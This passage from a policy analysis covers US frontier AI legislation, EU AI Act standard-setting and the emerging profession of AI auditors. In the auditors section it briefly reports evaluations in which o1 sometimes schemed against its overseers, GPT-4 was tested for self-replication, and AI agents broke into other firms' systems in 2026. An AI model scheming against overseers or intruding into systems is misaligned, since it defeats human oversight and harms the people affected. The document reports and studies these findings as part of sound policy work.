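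On the other reading, the companies are frightened of what they are building. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four. Such statements are easy to make, so a better test is whether a company has supported rules without getting preemption in return. Anthropic has done so by backing California's SB 53, and Amodei publicly opposed the ten-year ban on state laws in 2025. Anthropic also helped fund Public First, whose co-founder attacked the June draft's preemption clause.

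Anthropic's proposals have become more demanding too. In July 2025 it outlined legislation under which the largest developers would publish safety frameworks and test results. By June 2026 it wanted a statutory process through which the government could stop an unsafe release. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in such a process, which would have protected it from a repeat of Lutnick's letter. All developers gain from the time limits and hearings in the FRONTIER Act if the alternative is an abrupt order.

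So far, fear of the risk seems to explain Anthropic's position better, and a trade seems to explain OpenAI's better. The evidence on OpenAI isn't conclusive, because it has also supported state legislation. The coalition prediction holds whichever explanation is right, because a former opponent of audits came to support them when the bill included one uniform rule, a gain for that opponent.

### Trahan's November rewrite

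On November 19, Trahan released an outline that changes the bill's limit on states to "floor preemption", under which federal law displaces weaker state rules but leaves stricter ones in force. The July version requires companies to report incidents within 72 hours and would block a state rule that required a report within 24. Under the November version, companies would have to meet the state's deadline. The change is a better test of the companies' motives, because a developer that mainly wants uniform rules gains little from a floor. If OpenAI continues to support the revised bill, the sceptical reading becomes much weaker.

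The rewrite also goes further on safety. According to Trahan (2026), in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, it would give independent evaluators embedded access to the largest laboratories and require companies to report near misses. The government could order specific fixes, or pause a model, if a developer failed to reduce catastrophic risk adequately. Unlike the July bill, Trahan's description doesn't require the risk to be imminent. These powers would give the government much of the authority of a licensing body, though developers would still not need permission in advance.

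Trahan calls the July bill's requirements "table stakes" after the election. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, and Politico reported, according to Lau and colleagues, that Trahan may go ahead without him.

### Committees and votes

AI falls under many committees in Congress, and Saxena reports that the June draft could have gone to as many as eight in the House if filed as one bill. Its sponsors split it into 11 bills to avoid that. The Science Committee approved its share in July, but none of the 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September. The FRONTIER Act went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, and some of its provisions also went to the Science Committee. Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a combined bill ready for a floor vote in December.

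The new majority will inherit this arrangement. A select committee on AI could handle the subject in one place, but some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against one to protect their own jurisdictions. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker, declined in October to rule one out. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen had backed a joint committee on AI, but he lost the contest for Democratic leader to Chuck Schumer, who has not taken a position. The rival bills make the problem worse by giving power to different departments, each with its own committees in Congress.

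Democrats will also need at least four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that most bills require to overcome a filibuster. Overriding a veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives if every member voted, leaving Democrats 11 short in the Senate and 31 short in the House. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that the president has bristled at anything that could hinder the industry. Some Republicans want safeguards too, and a new House caucus on AI safety includes members of both parties. But AP found no consensus in early December on which ideas would go into a final bill, or on preemption.

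### An open window and no law

Kingdon's three conditions for a policy window all seem to be met. The summer's attacks gave officials a problem to solve, specialists have drafted detailed bills, and voters have elected a Congress more inclined to act. The theory should therefore predict a law, but none has passed.

A defender of Kingdon could reply that the political stream will not be ready until the new members take office in January, and that Trump's opposition may keep it from being ready even then. The facts are right, but the same reply could be used to excuse any failure to pass a law. A useful test has to name a date. Kingdon expects windows to close quickly, so if neither chamber has passed a frontier bill by the August 2027 recess, the claim that a window opened in the autumn of 2026 will look doubtful.

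The theory is also little help when a favourable election makes agreement harder. In July, a Republican and a Democrat had a bill that offered each side something. The election let Democrats ask for more in the House, but they still need Republican votes in the Senate and the president's signature. They can also turn to more state governments if the talks fail, because the party will hold 30 governorships and gained full control of six more states. Sabatier and Weible's warning about groups that can pursue their goals elsewhere applied before the election to companies waiting for federal preemption, and it now also applies to supporters of strict rules. When the bill lapses in January, Trahan will have to decide whether to introduce the floor version without Obernolte.

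## Standards bodies: how technical standards acquire legal force

The FRONTIER Act would leave the US Commerce Department to write the minimum requirements for safety frameworks. In Europe, two private organisations have been writing the technical detail of the AI Act since May 2023, and they published their first finished standard for it in July 2026. Few people outside the field followed this work, but delays in it helped postpone a large part of the Act.

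A technical standard describes an agreed way of doing something, such as testing a toy or securing a computer network, and companies are normally free to ignore it. Since 1985, EU lawmakers have limited many product laws to "essential requirements" and left the detail to standards bodies. The AI Act's high-risk rules follow this pattern. Article 17, for example, requires a company that sells software for ranking job applicants to run a quality management system, meaning procedures for designing, checking and correcting its product. The article lists the topics these procedures must cover but gives little guidance on how thorough they must be.

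### From request to presumption

In a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the European Commission set out how a standard comes to fill such a gap:

1. The Commission sends a request to one or more European standards bodies. For the AI Act it chose CEN, which covers most industries, and CENELEC, which covers electrical technology. The first request went out in May 2023, before the Act was final, and the Commission replaced it in 2025.
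2. Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), which CEN and CENELEC founded in June 2021, writes a draft. National standards bodies, such as France's AFNOR, appoint the experts. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026)) counts more than 1,000 contributors across five working groups and the national bodies. Commission officials attend and advise, but they don't vote or draft.
3. The national bodies open the draft to public comment, a stage called the enquiry.
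4. The national bodies hold a formal vote, in which larger countries' votes carry more weight.
5. The Commission checks the finished standard against the Act. If satisfied, it publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

Only the last step, the Commission's citation of the standard, has legal effect. From then on, a company that follows the standard has a presumption of conformity, so an authority that doubts its compliance has to show what is wrong. A company may ignore the standard and show that it complies in another way. The Commission can refuse to cite a bad standard, but it can't rewrite one. If the European Parliament or a member government objects after citation, the Commission can restrict or withdraw the reference.

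### More than a year late

The original request called for a final report by April 30, 2025, according to *Framework, Standards, Applications and Best practices of Responsible AI* (2025). No draft had reached the enquiry stage by then, and the first did so late that year.

Commission officials blamed a shortage of technical expertise, according to the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) helps to produce. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed every draft and criticised the level of detail, the scope and how the standards fitted together. Later that year, the Commission's comments on the cybersecurity draft led to a comprehensive rewrite. A more lenient Commission might have had its standards sooner, but companies could then have relied on weak ones.

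To save time, CEN and CENELEC decided in October 2025 to let drafts skip the formal vote after a successful enquiry. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls the measure exceptional and temporary. The committee would address comments from the enquiry only in the next version, while companies were already using the first. The quality management standard apparently did not skip the vote, since iTeh Standards' catalogue page *Artificial intelligence* records a formal vote that closed on June 11, 2026.

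That standard, EN 18286, was the first to finish. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on July 12, and the Commission's citation took effect on October 14, more than 17 months after the original deadline. The others were at various stages when their progress was last reported:

| Standard | Subject | Last reported step | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Cited in the Official Journal, October 2026 | Digital Policy Alert |
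| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Sent to enquiry in May 2026; publication planned for January 2027 | iTeh Standards |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging, transparency and human oversight | Enquiry planned for January 2026 | ETUC |
| prEN 18229-2 | Accuracy and robustness | Enquiry planned for February 2026 | ETUC |
| Untitled drafts | Risk management, datasets and bias | Still in drafting, December 2025 | ETUC |

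An employer's software supplier can therefore rely on a cited standard for its procedures, but the one for cybersecurity had not yet appeared.

The Commission used the delay in standards to justify postponing the high-risk rules. Its November 2025 proposal would have tied their start to the availability of standards and other guidance. Commissioner Virkkunen said this was "not about backing down from the rules", according to TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027*. Under the proposal, a private committee's pace would have helped determine when a statute applied, but legislators chose fixed dates instead. The preamble to the final text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), still gives late standards as a reason for the postponement.

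### The Commission's fallback

Article 41 of the AI Act lets the Commission write "common specifications" itself if standards bodies refuse a request, miss the deadline or deliver something inadequate. A company that follows them gets the same presumption of conformity as one that follows harmonised standards. The Commission must repeal them once a harmonised standard covers the same requirements.

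In February 2026 the Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to write common specifications, though the missed deadline seemed to invite them. It preferred to support JTC 21 and perhaps fill gaps with guidance, which gives no presumption of conformity, and it would reconsider if the finished standards proved deficient. Writing specifications would also have required expertise that JTC 21 was short of. The power to write them may still be useful as a threat, because committee members who want influence over the text have a reason to finish before officials take over.

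### Standards that bind by contract or reference

Two worldwide standards bodies, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. It describes a management system for AI in which a company sets a policy, assesses its risks, assigns responsibilities, checks its own work and corrects the problems it finds. An outside certifier can inspect the system and issue a certificate. Amazon's cloud business and Anthropic announced their certificates within about a year of the standard's publication.

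A technical standard can bind a company through a contract, without any statute. A bank, for example, might refuse to buy AI software from a supplier that isn't certified to the standard, and write the certification into the contract. If the supplier then lets its certificate lapse, the bank can cancel or sue. But only the customer can enforce that duty, and a certificate covers the supplier's procedures without showing that any particular model is safe.

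The Commission judged ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable for Article 17 of the AI Act, although adopting it could have saved time. CEN and ISO have had a cooperation agreement since 1991, and *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025) points out that JTC 21 can adopt international standards directly. The Commission's objection was that the standard rests on a different idea of risk. ISO management standards deal with uncertainty about an organisation's own objectives, whereas the AI Act deals with harm to people's health, safety and rights. A recruitment program that rejects qualified women might pose little risk to its maker's objectives but a large risk to the applicants. CEN and CENELEC nevertheless put ISO/IEC 42001 to an enquiry as an ordinary European standard, so companies may end up using it alongside a separate standard for Article 17.

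In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, writes guidance but doesn't regulate companies. Its AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, is voluntary. Such guidance binds only when a statute, order or contract refers to it. Federal law makes NIST's core computer security standards compulsory for federal agencies. Colorado's 2024 AI law, as first enacted, gave companies a defence if they followed the NIST framework or ISO/IEC 42001, and Texas passed a similar provision in 2025 for NIST's generative AI guidance. Biden's executive order on AI tied the red-team reports it required to NIST guidance, until Trump revoked the order.

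NIST also houses CAISI, the centre that tests frontier models by agreement with developers, but CAISI can't block a release.

### Why frontier models have no harmonised standard

The Commission's request covers only high-risk systems. The AI Act also provides for harmonised standards for general-purpose models, but until they exist, providers have only the Code of Practice. The Code protects providers less than a harmonised standard would, because the preamble to the 2026 amendments confirms that codes give no presumption of conformity.

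Management standards are easier to write than standards for frontier models because they require only that a company have a procedure and follow it. A frontier standard would have to specify which tests reveal a dangerous ability and what result is acceptable. The checklist that Commission officials apply to harmonised standards requires reproducible tests and wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices. Few tests of a model's ability to help with a biological weapon would meet those requirements, since results vary with the prompts, the tools and the tester's skill. NIST published drafts of a guide to misuse risks from powerful models in July 2024 and January 2025, but the guide is voluntary and sets no pass mark. China could set pass marks for chatbots in 2024 because it was testing the content of their answers rather than their dangerous abilities.

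### Who sits on the committee

Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, counted 143 members of JTC 21 for its January 2025 report *Bias Baked In*. It classed 55 percent as representing companies or consultancies and 9 percent as representing civil society. The Commission cites a survey that the committee's own inclusiveness group began in March 2025, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts.

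The two counts may differ mainly over consultants. The campaigners grouped consultancies with companies, while a self-employed consultant could tick "independent" in the survey even if a technology company was paying them. The survey results also depended on who answered. The Commission has no official figures on affiliations, because the committee's online platform lists only the national body that appointed each expert. The code of conduct forbids participants to reveal one another's affiliations without consent. The campaigners therefore asked that consultants be required to name their clients, which would do more to resolve the dispute than another survey.

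Head counts are also a poor measure of influence. If each of the five working groups met online for three hours a week, a large company could send a different specialist to each, but a consumer group's only specialist would spend almost two working days a week in meetings, not counting time to read drafts. In December 2025 the risk management group alone was finishing a review of more than 400 requests to reconsider earlier decisions. ETUC's April 2025 newsletter reported that JTC 21 had issued a health and safety paper with advice on managing stress from heavy workloads.

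Four organisations receive EU money to represent small firms, consumers, environmental interests and workers. Their combined grants average about €4.2 million a year and cover work on standards in every subject. According to CEN-CENELEC (2026), they may join working groups as experts and attach opinions that voters can read during a ballot, but they are only observers on technical committees. They still have some influence, since Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, leads the working group that wrote EN 18286. The environmental organisation mostly monitors the work on AI.

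The Commission answers complaints about corporate dominance by saying that the work needs industry's technical knowledge and that companies are the main users of the standards. It rejected applying its expert groups' conflict-of-interest rules to the committee because they would exclude AI providers. This reasoning is persuasive for a standard on how software should record events, but less so for one that has to settle how much error is tolerable, or for whom. An engineer can measure how often a system wrongly rejects applicants, but has no special authority to decide how often is too often. The European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence* notes that the AI request leaves standards bodies with "broader discretionary choices" about protecting fundamental rights.

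### Are the standards law?

The EU's Court of Justice has partly answered how technical standards acquire legal force in two cases. In the first, an Irish builder, James Elliott Construction, sued its supplier over stone that had swollen under a youth centre in Dublin. The Irish Supreme Court asked whether the EU court could interpret the harmonised standard for such stone. In October 2016 the EU court ruled that it could, because a harmonised standard is part of EU law even though a private body wrote it. It also expected the Commission to monitor the drafting in detail.

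If standards are law, charging people to read them is hard to defend, but standards bodies sell copies to fund themselves. The Commission refused to give two non-profit groups, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, copies of standards that mostly concerned toy safety. In March 2024 the court found an overriding public interest in disclosure. The Commission accepts that it must disclose harmonised standards once it has cited them, so anyone should now be able to request EN 18286.

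The public can read a finished rule but may be unable to find out who proposed its wording. The Commission argues that drafts have no legal effect and that releasing working papers would harm CEN and CENELEC commercially. In April 2026 the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, pointed out that the court had not decided whether the public could see minutes or lists of participants (European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*). Her inquiry followed a complaint from Corporate Europe Observatory. On November 25 she found no maladministration but encouraged the Commission to press standards bodies for more openness (European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026).

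### Influence without attention

Kingdon, Baumgartner and Jones all treat attention as the scarce resource in politics, and JTC 21 attracts very little. CEN and CENELEC counted about 500 subscribers to the newsletter that explains the committee's work to outsiders. The Commission's request lists the subjects, so the committee doesn't choose its own agenda. Drafts moved forward when experts had answered the comments, and neither ChatGPT's release nor the summer incidents of 2026 opened anything like a policy window there.

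The coalition framework is more useful, since companies and rights groups hold different beliefs about how much protection people need. But public opinion, demonstrators and friendly legislators help little in a working group. Standards committees work by consensus, which usually means no sustained opposition, so a participant who understands the text and keeps attending can block or reshape a clause without winning a vote. Outsiders can't easily check whether members form lasting coalitions, because the minutes and affiliations are confidential.

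In *The New Global Rulers* (2011), a study of private bodies that write rules for world markets, Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli argue that such rules create winners and losers, because firms whose practices differ from the chosen standard must pay to change. To influence a standard, firms need technical knowledge and money, but also early information about proposals and a way to present a common position. The last two depend on how standard-setting is organised at home. European countries typically have one national body that gathers domestic views and represents them internationally. The American system is split among hundreds of competing organisations, so American firms often learn of a proposal late or arrive with conflicting positions.

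Büthe and Mattli's account implies that people who work through a national body from the start will do best in JTC 21. Some campaigners seem to have understood this. The non-profit SaferAI attended the November 2025 plenary in Copenhagen as part of a national delegation. Large American companies can join through their European offices. The account also explains why a late complaint to the Ombudsman achieved little for the drafts already under way. Testing it properly would require meeting minutes that show who raised an issue first.

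Büthe and Mattli's theory fits less well where a public authority makes the final decision. They were mainly explaining contests inside private bodies, whereas the Commission rejected ISO/IEC 42001 for Article 17 after ISO and IEC had agreed on it. *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* (Crum, 2025) describes a pattern closer to the Commission's decision. Under Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin's theory of "experimentalist governance", authorities facing an uncertain problem keep their own rules, watch one another and copy selectively. Crum expects the AI Act to influence other countries and be influenced by them, without becoming the single global rule.

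The older theories become useful again once a dispute leaves the committee. Corporate Europe Observatory couldn't get the minutes from the standards bodies, so it went to the Commission and then the Ombudsman, a clear case of venue shopping. Kingdon's account fits the postponement of the high-risk rules. Companies had wanted a pause for their own reasons, and officials could present it as a solution to the missing standards.

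The known causes of the drafting delay are too few experts, too many comments and drafts that failed the Commission's review. A follower of Stigler might suspect that companies slowed the work to gain more time, since they had a motive and supplied many of the experts, but they also wanted the legal certainty that a finished standard brings. If the remaining standards are late again in 2027, companies could make the same case for more time, but the new start dates are fixed, so Parliament and the Council would have to pass another law to move them.

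## Auditors and evaluators: building the profession that an audit mandate needs

Illinois will require yearly audits of the largest AI developers from January 2028, but nobody yet licenses AI auditors, and no standards committee has settled what they should check. The people whose work is closest to auditing belong to a few small groups that started by testing models for dangerous abilities at the developers' invitation.

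### From invited testers to a proposed profession

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) grew out of a team at the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit in California. Before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI let the team test whether the model could copy itself to other computers and gather resources on its own. The team concluded that it could not do so effectively, though it had tested earlier versions than the one OpenAI released. Apollo Research, which started in London that year, specialises in deception. Before OpenAI released its o1 model in 2024, Apollo found that o1 sometimes schemed against its overseers when its instructions strongly pushed it towards a goal.

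Government institutes joined in on the same voluntary terms. The US AI Safety Institute signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, and later chose a private company, Scale AI, as its first outside evaluator. Scale AI's *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI* describes a plan in which officials would help design the tests and outsiders would run them, sparing governments the cost of a large testing staff. But Scale also sold training data to model developers, and in June 2025 Meta bought nearly half of the company.

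After AI agents broke into other firms' systems in the summer of 2026, developers turned to outside evaluators for help. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) names METR, Apollo and Transluce among the few small groups that do this work, most of them non-profits. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed outside evaluators in the company, and Sam Altman of OpenAI quickly endorsed the idea.

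Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) to turn this testing into auditing. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Brundage and colleagues, proposes four AI Assurance Levels based on how much confidence an audit can justify. At level 1, an auditor examines particular systems for a limited time and relies heavily on what the company provides. At level 2, the auditor sees more and relies less on the company. Levels 3 and 4 move towards continuous checks that would expose a company trying to deceive its auditors, and level 4 should be strong enough to support a treaty between rival countries. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier developers generally and level 2 soon for the most advanced, but they don't think anyone can reach levels 3 or 4 yet.

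The Illinois audit doesn't fit neatly on this scale, because the auditor sees more documents than many testers do but doesn't have to test a model.

Fathom, a non-profit, has campaigned for governments to credential private assessors, which it calls independent verification organizations (IVOs). Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield described an earlier version of this idea in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019). They proposed that governments set the outcomes they want and make companies buy oversight from government-licensed private regulators.

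### What a tester can see

Someone who tests a model only through its public website learns little more than a customer would. Testers learn more if they can also examine an unreleased version, a version without safeguards, the model's step-by-step reasoning, or internal records of how the company trained it. So far, developers have mostly decided how much of this access to give. METR's August 2025 report on GPT-5 describes unusually good access, including to the model's reasoning, but adds that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text.

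In June 2026, Anthropic proposed a legal minimum for evaluations, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2026) reproduced in its analysis of SB 813. An evaluator would see the developer's unredacted risk report, use the developer's most capable models and receive reasonable answers to questions. The evaluator would then publish a review that stated any disagreement with the developer's main claims. The developer could keep confidential details out of the review but generally couldn't suppress criticism.

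Access also depends on staff being willing to talk. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, told CNBC they believed they were dismissed over how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak up. If that fear is widespread, a right to interview staff will be much less useful, whatever the reason for the dismissals.

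Even with full access, auditors would face a scientific problem. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, which studies how humans might lose control of AI, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that results are hard to apply outside the settings where a model was tested. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, added that evaluations become less accurate as testers move from single models to groups of agents. An auditor who checks only whether a company followed its own procedures avoids this problem, but learns less about how dangerous the model is.

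### Who pays, and how many could do the work

METR does not take payment from developers for its evaluations, though it uses free model access and computing credits from them. Even so, Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the labs so that the labs will keep working with them, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

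Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, list ordinary conflicts of interest. Many assessors are small and can depend on one company's contracts to stay in business. Some staff come from AI companies and hold shares they can't sell for years. Others may hope for a job at a company they assess. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a separate body to accredit and fund evaluators, because AI companies now select the vendors that do outside assessments.

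Few people are qualified to audit frontier AI systems. Hatheway writes in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (2026) that most researchers capable of evaluating these systems work for the labs that build them, and that nearly 70 percent of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector.

How much this matters depends on the kind of audit. Suppose seven developers each need ten auditors for three months a year:

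7 developers x 10 people x 0.25 years = 17.5 person-years

That is manageable, especially for the Illinois audits, since a large accounting firm already knows how to check compliance with written procedures and could hire a few AI specialists. Permanent embedded teams of the same size would need 70 full-time people, who would have to judge whether safeguards work. Perhaps a handful of organisations could attempt that today, and some would have to stop doing other research.

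### California regulates auditors before it requires audits

By July 2026, California legislators had removed audit requirements from four AI bills, including SB 53. The Assembly committee attributed this partly to an objection that four business groups had made in a letter. The groups called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent", with no common audit procedures and no rules of professional conduct. Supporters of audits responded with two bills to fill some of these gaps, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed both on September 9.

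AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, regulates who may conduct AI audits. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) explains that from January 1, 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering with California's Government Operations Agency. A covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. Mondaq adds that auditors may not check their own earlier work and must keep reports for at least ten years. Licensed accountants are exempt from some of the rules because the state's accountancy board already supervises them. A group that only measured whether a model could help someone build a weapon might not be conducting a covered audit, so it is unclear whether METR would have to register.

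SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, creates a higher, optional credential. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the same agency must write criteria for designating auditors as IVOs and procedures for suspending them. An IVO must have technical expertise in assessing AI risks. It may accept a market-rate fee from the company it assesses, but not one that depends on the result. The law gives IVOs no right to see a developer's models or records.

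Neither law requires developers to hire an auditor, and SB 813 states this explicitly. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) mentions California's "new audit requirements", but those requirements apply to auditors. From 2029, the state will restrict who can audit an AI company.

### A smaller legal reward

SB 813 originally gave developers a strong reason to volunteer for certification. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that under the first version, the attorney general would have approved private bodies to certify models. If someone sued over an injury from a certified model, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise.

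Under the final law, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," such a lawsuit, so a judge or jury can decide how much weight to give it. Mondaq suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor, which gives companies some reason to commission one. An audit could also hurt a company, since a victim's lawyer could use a report describing a fault that the company never fixed.

An intermediate version of the bill would have created a seven-member commission to write safety standards. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven people couldn't know enough about health care, finance, infrastructure and every other field that uses AI. Legislators dropped the commission and told the agency to convene working groups, which must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The final version had no mandate, no commission and no strong legal shield,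 so there was less to oppose. The Senate passed it 37 to 0, after passing an earlier version 31 to 7.

### Who backed the laws and who objected

Fathom sponsored SB 813. The committee's list of supporters includes Omidyar Network, a philanthropic group; Children Now; Oakland Privacy; and Eticas, a company that audits algorithms. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), OpenAI backed both laws and at the same time asked Congress for mandatory national safety requirements. Bauer-Kahan told CBS News that industry couldn't be left to "grade its own homework".

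The Business Software Alliance, a trade group for software companies, opposed both bills. It argued that a separate California auditing regime would further fragment the rules while national and international standards were still developing. In a letter about an earlier version of AB 1405, BSA (2025) also called AI auditing immature and preferred impact assessments, in which companies analyse the likely effects of their own products.

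The profession's immaturity is a good reason not to order audits immediately, but a weak reason not to register auditors, because registration and conduct rules help a profession mature. The objection about fragmentation is stronger. TechNet, another trade group, noted that Ohio was considering an IVO scheme and Connecticut a pilot programme, each with different assumptions. Under SB 813, the agency must align its criteria with existing professional standards where practicable, and accept similar reports that companies have already commissioned. If other states don't do likewise, an auditor could need several credentials for the same work.

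The Senate Committee on Appropriations (2025) reported an estimate that an earlier version of AB 1405 would cost the state $5 million to $10 million a year to run, though auditors' fees will cover part of the cost.

### Executive Order N-9-26

Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom moved up the agency's deadlines. *Executive Order N-9-26* (Governor of California, 2026) gives the agency until May 1, 2027, to publish the IVO criteria, eight months earlier than SB 813 requires. The registry must open by December 1, 2027, thirteen months ahead of the statutory deadline. The ban on unregistered auditors still starts in 2029 because the order did not amend the statute.

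The order also asked for advice on stricter laws, including whether developers should have IVOs on site and whether an IVO should regularly test a "kill switch" for frontier models. The agency reported on November 16, after consulting four outside experts, including Hadfield. It proposed that the state set minimum safety standards and license the organisations that check compliance. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* adds that IVOs would need sufficient access to the models and would give the state their unredacted findings.

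The most important proposal for independence is to have state officials, not developers, choose which auditor assesses which company, but the experts only asked California to consider it. None of the proposals is binding until legislators pass it, and they can introduce bills from December 7. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, told MLex (2026) that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit".

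### What financial auditors learned about independence

American companies that sell shares to the public have had to publish audited accounts since the 1930s, and they pay their own auditors. In 2000, the energy company Enron paid Arthur Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. Koivula and Tlaie write that Andersen ignored signs of fraud rather than risk upsetting a valuable client. Enron collapsed in 2001, and Andersen collapsed soon after.

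Enron's fees were less than 1 percent of Andersen's worldwide revenue, although they mattered far more to its Houston office. An AI auditor with three clients paying equal fees would lose a third of its income if one left. The market is so small that this dependence will be normal unless auditors have other business or someone other than the client pays them.

Congress responded to Enron with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. California's rules are weaker on most of the same points:

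| Safeguard | US company audits since 2002 | AI audits in California | Sources for California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | A committee of independent directors chooses | The developer chooses, if it wants an audit | GovBuddy |
| Other work for the client | The law bans most consulting | The auditor must decline if a relationship would reasonably be expected to impair objectivity | Mondaq |
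| Taking a job with the client | Audit staff must wait a year before taking certain top posts | No job talks during the audit; legislators dropped a 12-month wait afterwards | CalMatters |
| Checks on auditors | A public board inspects audit firms | The agency may investigate alleged violations | CalMatters |

Sarbanes-Oxley left companies paying their auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo and colleagues, describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that tested a more radical change. Industrial plants there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors tended to report readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the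 plants they audited then polluted less.

The study by Duflo and colleagues is the best evidence for letting California officials assign auditors, but it only partly applies to AI. The study changed several things at once, so assignment alone may not have made the difference. The researchers could also measure a chimney's emissions again, but there is no comparably precise way to recheck a judgement that a model's safeguards are adequate.

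### Mandate first or profession first

The history of accounting also bears on whether lawmakers should order audits before a profession exists to do them. New York began licensing public accountants in 1896, almost four decades before Congress required audits, and many large companies hired auditors voluntarily long before the mandate. In 1933, a senator asked Arthur Carter, a leading New York accountant, who audited the auditors, and Carter replied, "Our conscience." Public inspection of auditors came almost seventy years after the mandate.

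Germany's technical inspection associations, known as TÜV, also started without a mandate. After a boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865, more than 20 business owners founded an association to inspect and insure boilers, as Koivula and Tlaie recount. Both cases support building the profession first, but both professions had decades to develop, whereas AI companies release new models every few months.

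The argument for a mandate is that few people will train as AI auditors, and few investors or donors will fund them, until somebody has to buy audits. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that evaluators need "a viable business model". The argument against is that auditors without agreed standards will only check paperwork, and a clean report might then reassure the public more than it should. Matt Schruers, who heads the technology trade group CCIA, said in December that lawmakers must first define what an audit would measure (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). That condition is reasonable, but companies employ most of the people who could write the definition, so they could use it to postpone audits indefinitely.

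Without coordinating, Illinois has created demand for auditors while California is creating credentials for them. California's registry is due to open one month before the Illinois duty begins, and auditors could show their California registration to clients who need an Illinois audit. Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, continuing assessments would start only once an IVO is licensed.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) argues in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that the government must supply independent checks at first because no private assurance market exists yet. Under its plan, the government could gradually hand these checks over to private assessors it approves, but would always keep the power to act when they fail.

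ARI is probably right about capacity, since a government can pay specialists without relying on developers' fees, as Britain does at its AI Security Institute. But CAISI still needs developers' consent to test their models, and officials restricted Anthropic's models in June without publishing an evaluation.

The plan would also expand government, which Republicans tend to resist more than Democrats do. Doug Fiefia, whose AI safety bill failed in Utah in March, says legislators there are considering mandatory audits but want to avoid expanding government. Private auditors are attractive in a state like Utah partly because they aren't government officials. Keith reports that the legislators are also trying to prevent conflicts of interest when companies choose and pay their auditors.

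### People who gather around an instrument

The backers of SB 813 agreed mainly on a policy instrument, a private assessor with a public credential. Unlike members of an advocacy coalition, they shared few beliefs about the problem. The Alliance for Secure AI worries about advanced systems, Mothers Against Media Addiction worries about children, and OpenAI sells the products that both groups want checked.

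Jan-Peter Voß and Arno Simons called such groups instrument constituencies in *Instrument constituencies and the supply side of policy innovation* (2014), a study of emissions trading. Economists, officials, consultants, brokers and companies that verified emissions came to depend on emissions trading for their careers, income or expertise. They improved it and carried it from American air pollution rules to climate policy. Voß and Simons argue that people join partly because they expect the instrument to solve a public problem and partly because it promises them a role.

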